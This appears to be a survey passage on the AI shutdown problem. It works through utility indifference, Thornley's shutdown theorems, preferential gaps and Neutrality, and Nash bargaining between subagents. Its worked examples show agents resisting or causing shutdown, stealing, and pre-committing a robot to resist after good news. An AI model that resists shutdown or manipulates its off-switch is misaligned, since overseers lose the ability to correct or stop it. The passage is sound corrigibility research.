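Under sane pure bets, the agent must prefer B to A, because both make a press equally likely and B has the higher expected utility. Under weak indifference, it must prefer C to B, because C is better by 0.1 with or without a press. By the same reasoning, it must prefer D to C and A to D, so its preferences are circular. The post shows how to construct such a case for any utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another.

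Utility indifference satisfies weak indifference and violates sane pure bets. The compensated agent considers only the no-press column, so it picks A, which is really worth 0.1, instead of an option worth 0.8. In the post's own example, shutdown neglect leads such an agent to accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is.

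Charging the agent a premium doesn't help here. The two-branch scheme weights the two utility columns by a fixed q. It picks A or C whatever the value of q, and each is really worth 0.1. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser picks B or D instead, giving up 0.1 to influence the button.

The same reader questioned whether programmers should want sane pure bets at all. An AI tasked with making people more intelligent, for example, could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence and also rewrites people's values so that they never want to stop it. Both plans leave the chance of a press near zero, so the condition favours the virus if it yields more utility. This objection is serious because the condition depends on how likely a press is, regardless of how the agent brought that about. The proof remains valid, but programmers may have less reason to regret what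 it rules out.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that need not maximise expected utility. The first concerns an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, where the choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem requires six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available (Option Set Independence).
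- It predicts its own next choices and uses those predictions to judge its present options.
- It does not mind tampering as such, only what follows from it.
- It doesn't care if probability moves between prospects that it considers equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X to a lower one, with Y as the alternative.

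An agent that meets these conditions will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The proof treats the three actions as different mixtures of the same two prospects, so the last condition determines which action the agent chooses. This theorem does have a close counterpart in economics, the equal-payoff result for cheap talk, which depends on the same two incentives.

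*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions how much the First Theorem shows, because an agent can prefer to continue and still obey a request to stop. A dog that has picked up something disgusting, for example, would rather eat it but drops it when its owner asks. That is a fair point about obedience, but the theorem is about what the agent does before anybody asks, and a dog that has learned to expect the request may well run out of earshot.

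The Second Theorem explains why agents will so often have a preference about the button. It has three conditions. Two of them, Option Set Independence and transitivity, carry over from the first theorem. The third is completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Now take any prospects X and Y between which the agent has no preference. The theorem states that:

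1. The agent prefers anything better than X to Y, and anything better than Y to X.
2. It prefers Y to anything worse than X, and X to anything worse than Y.

The proof is short. By completeness, an agent without a preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. If it also prefers X⁺ to X, then by transitivity it prefers X⁺ to Y. The other three cases work the same way.

Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 4 facts and a long one with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to that short life, and that short life to a long one with 1. For each short life, there is therefore at most one long life that the agent finds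 equally good. It is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in at least 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down. By the First Theorem, it will often act on such preferences.

According to Thornley, Armstrong's compensated agents escape the impossibility result by violating Option Set Independence. In the running example, the value of shutdown depends on what the agent could have had instead. The same shutdown is worth 100 to the agent when continuing would have been worth 100, but 120 when continuing would have been worth 120.

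Thornley's Third Theorem adds the assumption that the agent is patient. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it spends an idle day before being shut down. It then prefers discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and idling tomorrow, and it is indifferent between that second option and discovering 50 today and being shut down right afterward. By transitivity, the agent would give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more.

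The full theorem also allows for the opposite case, in which the agent makes a sacrifice to bring about shutdown. Its conditions are Option Set Independence, completeness, transitivity, some patience, and indifference between lives that have the same utility at every step and end at the same time. Designers could make the agent impatient, but an agent that hardly values the future is of little use. Nayebi's guarantee for long projects involves a similar tradeoff, since it held only for very impatient assistants.

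### What the shutdown theorems descend from

These are conditions on an agent's preferences, and they don't involve a second party, a payment or private information. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used similar conditions in the 1940s to prove when an agent behaves as though it maximised expected utility. Thornley calls the use of such conditions to design artificial agents "constructive decision theory". The steps from transitivity come from the economist Amartya Sen. Robert Aumann, whose work with Sergiu Hart underlies the cheap-talk result, studied utility without completeness in 1962. The shutdown theorems therefore draw on economics, but on the theory of individual choice, which economists share with philosophers, and not on mechanism design.

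The conflict between sane pure bets and weak indifference also has a precedent in decision theory. In an example by the philosopher James M. Joyce, a shady character offers to protect a driver's parked car for $10. The driver would rather have kept the $10 whether the windscreen turns out to be intact or smashed, but should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Decision theorists have discussed cases like this since the 1960s. An option can be better in every case and still be the wrong choice if choosing it changes which case comes about. Weak indifference requires an agent to ignore this when the cases are the button being pressed and not being pressed, so it was bound to conflict with maximizing expected utility.

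### A gap instead of a tie

Thornley avoids the impossibility by giving up completeness. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent prefers making six paperclips in two steps to making five in two steps, but it has no preference between either of these and making any number in three steps. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

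Lacking a preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them, as Thornley explains with ice cream. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always take mint with chips over plain mint. No utility scale can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint flavours, whose utilities differ. Philosophers call this kind of absent preference a preferential gap.

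A slight improvement to one option breaks indifference but not a gap. In the running example, compensation makes a press worth 100, the same as continuing. If continuing improves by 1 and the compensation doesn't change, the agent prefers to continue and would give up a little utility to block a press. Programmers can only prevent this by recalculating f whenever the agent's prospects change. An agent with a gap between the two options would still have no preference after the improvement, even if continuing improved by 1,000, so the programmers would have no exact balance to maintain.

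Thornley argues that choosing at random between long and short lives would not lead a competent agent to resist shutdown half the time. The agent never faces that choice directly, because every real action leaves some chance of each length. Instead, it compares actions one length at a time. In one example, a paperclip maker can allow shutdown, which gives it 1 paperclip now and a 10% chance of surviving to make 2 more, or resist, which gives it nothing now and a 90% chance of surviving to make 2. An ordinary maximiser resists, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because doing so yields more paperclips whether shutdown comes early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2).

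Thornley calls this property Neutrality. The agent never gives up anything to shift probability between shorter and longer lives, which amounts to weak indifference applied to the time of shutdown. Thornley denies that the agent repeats the mistake of a driver who keeps the $10. The driver would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one, but the agent does not prefer a longer life with 2 paperclips to a shorter one with 1.

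Neutrality alone leaves many choices open, because one action may be better if shutdown comes early and another if it comes late. With further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its utility for each trajectory length and ignores how likely each length is. Designers can scale these utilities so that the agent acts as if the lengths had whatever fixed probabilities the designers choose.

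This brings the proposal very close to the two-branch scheme, in which q plays the same role. With equal weights on an early and a late shutdown, the agent in the preparation example would spend 25, which is the right amount if a press is 50% likely. Thornley points out that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents act as though they will never be shut down, whereas this one acts as though it cannot change when shutdown will happen. It can therefore plan for shutdown. The incomplete preferences matter in training, but in use, where every action leaves some chance of every trajectory length, Neutrality+ gives the agent a complete ranking of its actions.

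The proposal also includes a training method, which Armstrong's lacks. Designers lower an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which teaches it to vary the length at random. Thornley reports that this has worked well in tests on simple agents.

### The price of ignoring probabilities

Since a neutral agent satisfies weak indifference, it must violate sane pure bets. With equal weights it would choose plan A or C in the table, like the two-branch scheme. It can also be reckless, as Thornley shows with an agent that earns money for its user. Honest work brings $1 now and almost certainly lets the agent survive to earn another $100, for an average of $100. Theft brings $2 now but leaves the agent only a 1% chance of surviving to earn the $100, for an average of $3. The agent steals because theft earns $1 more at each length.

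Thornley replies that any agent that is less than perfectly aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down afterwards. They can then, he adds, retrain it to care about not stealing, and repeat the process until its choices are acceptable. These replies are good for petty theft but weaker for harm that nobody can undo, such as the damage from machinery that won't stop.

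Hudson objects that the proposal can reduce performance and that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were guaranteed. The second problem arises because the proposal ignores how likely each length is. After a shutdown command, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run still gives that case full weight, so it may prepare for a future that will almost certainly not come.

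Thornley's paper contains part of a reply to Hudson, though Thornley does not present it as one. Designers can reduce the weight on long trajectories, but a fixed weight that suits the agent after a shutdown command would make it too short-sighted before one. Thornley also allows designers to define shutdown as the moment when the agent receives the signal. Continuing to run after a command would then not lengthen the trajectory, but something other than Neutrality would have to make the agent obey. Hudson's first objection is consistent with *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, which concludes that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a "high safety tax" on performance.

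Another worry is that the agent won't keep the gaps in its preferences. Somebody who prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint, might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint, ending up with something worse than they started with. Critics argued that such agents follow plans that are worse by their own standards. Petersen (2023) offers theorems to the contrary in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan at the outset, such as never ending up with plain mint, and stick to it.

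*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a subtler way for the gaps to close. Suppose an agent expects a press 60% of the time, a good result without a press 20% of the time, and a bad result without a press 20% of the time. It could arrange for a press in every bad case and block an equal number of presses elsewhere, replacing them with good results. The agent would then decide when presses happen and avoid all the bad results, while the total probability of a press stayed at 60%.

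In a comment on that post, Thornley replied that planning ahead can turn a gap into a preference but cannot reverse an existing preference. Resisting shutdown uses up resources, so the agent already prefers not to resist. The 2025 paper also concedes that a neutral agent can gain by committing itself in advance to resist after good news, for example by building a robot to do the resisting. In its example, the robot raises the average earnings of the longer life from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves those of the shorter life at $2. If the two lengths have equal weight and the robot costs the same in both, the agent is deterred only if the robot costs more than about $0.42. Without a binding device, the agent would not resist once the news arrived, so Thornley expects the problem to be minor in practice. That expectation, like Holtman's advice about the button, depends on making interference use up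 enough resources.

### Bargaining between two subagents

At least one writer has also applied economic bargaining theory directly to the shutdown button. The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell had suggested building an agent as a compromise between two subagents, one that pursues the original goal and one that pursues shutdown, but did not specify how the two should agree. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) tests the standard economic answer, Nash bargaining.

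John Nash proved around 1950 that only one rule for dividing the gains from a bargain meets four conditions. The rule is to choose the outcome with the greatest product of the two sides' utilities. The conditions are that the rule leaves no way to benefit one side without hurting the other, treats the two sides alike, ignores the scale on which each measures utility, and gives the same result if somebody removes an option that neither side would have chosen.

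A.H. therefore gives the agent the utility U_N × U_S. If someone presses the shutdown button, U_S is positive when the agent shuts down and 0 when it does not. Not shutting down then gives a total utility of zero, so the agent shuts down, provided that U_N is positive when it does. If no one presses the button, U_S is a constant, c.

The agent still cares whether the button is pressed. Suppose U_N is 0.8 if the agent continues and 0.1 if it shuts down, and U_S is 1 for an obedient shutdown. A press is worth 0.1 and no press is worth 0.8c. At c = 0.5 the agent wants to prevent a press, and at c = 0.1 it wants to cause one. Only c = 0.125 makes it indifferent, and that indifference ends as soon as its prospects change. Keeping the two values equal would require a correction that depends on the agent's first action, which is utility indifference again.

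An economist might object that A.H. maximises the expected value of a product, whereas Nash's rule multiplies the two expected values. That change doesn't rescue the scheme either. At c = 0.5, if both sides would get nothing without an agreement, the product is

(0.8 − 0.7p) × (0.5 + 0.5p),

which is highest when p, the chance of a press, is about 0.07. The agent would then try to bring the chance of a press to 7%, whatever the programmers wanted.

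A.H. presents the result as an illustration of the difficulties, not a refutation of Wentworth and Lorell, and suggests trying other bargaining rules. In a comment, Wentworth pointed out that the main thing missing is the original proposal's requirement that each subagent judge its prospects as though somebody had set the button from outside, so that neither can gain by influencing it. This requirement comes from causal reasoning, and Taylor's causal indifference uses it without bargaining.
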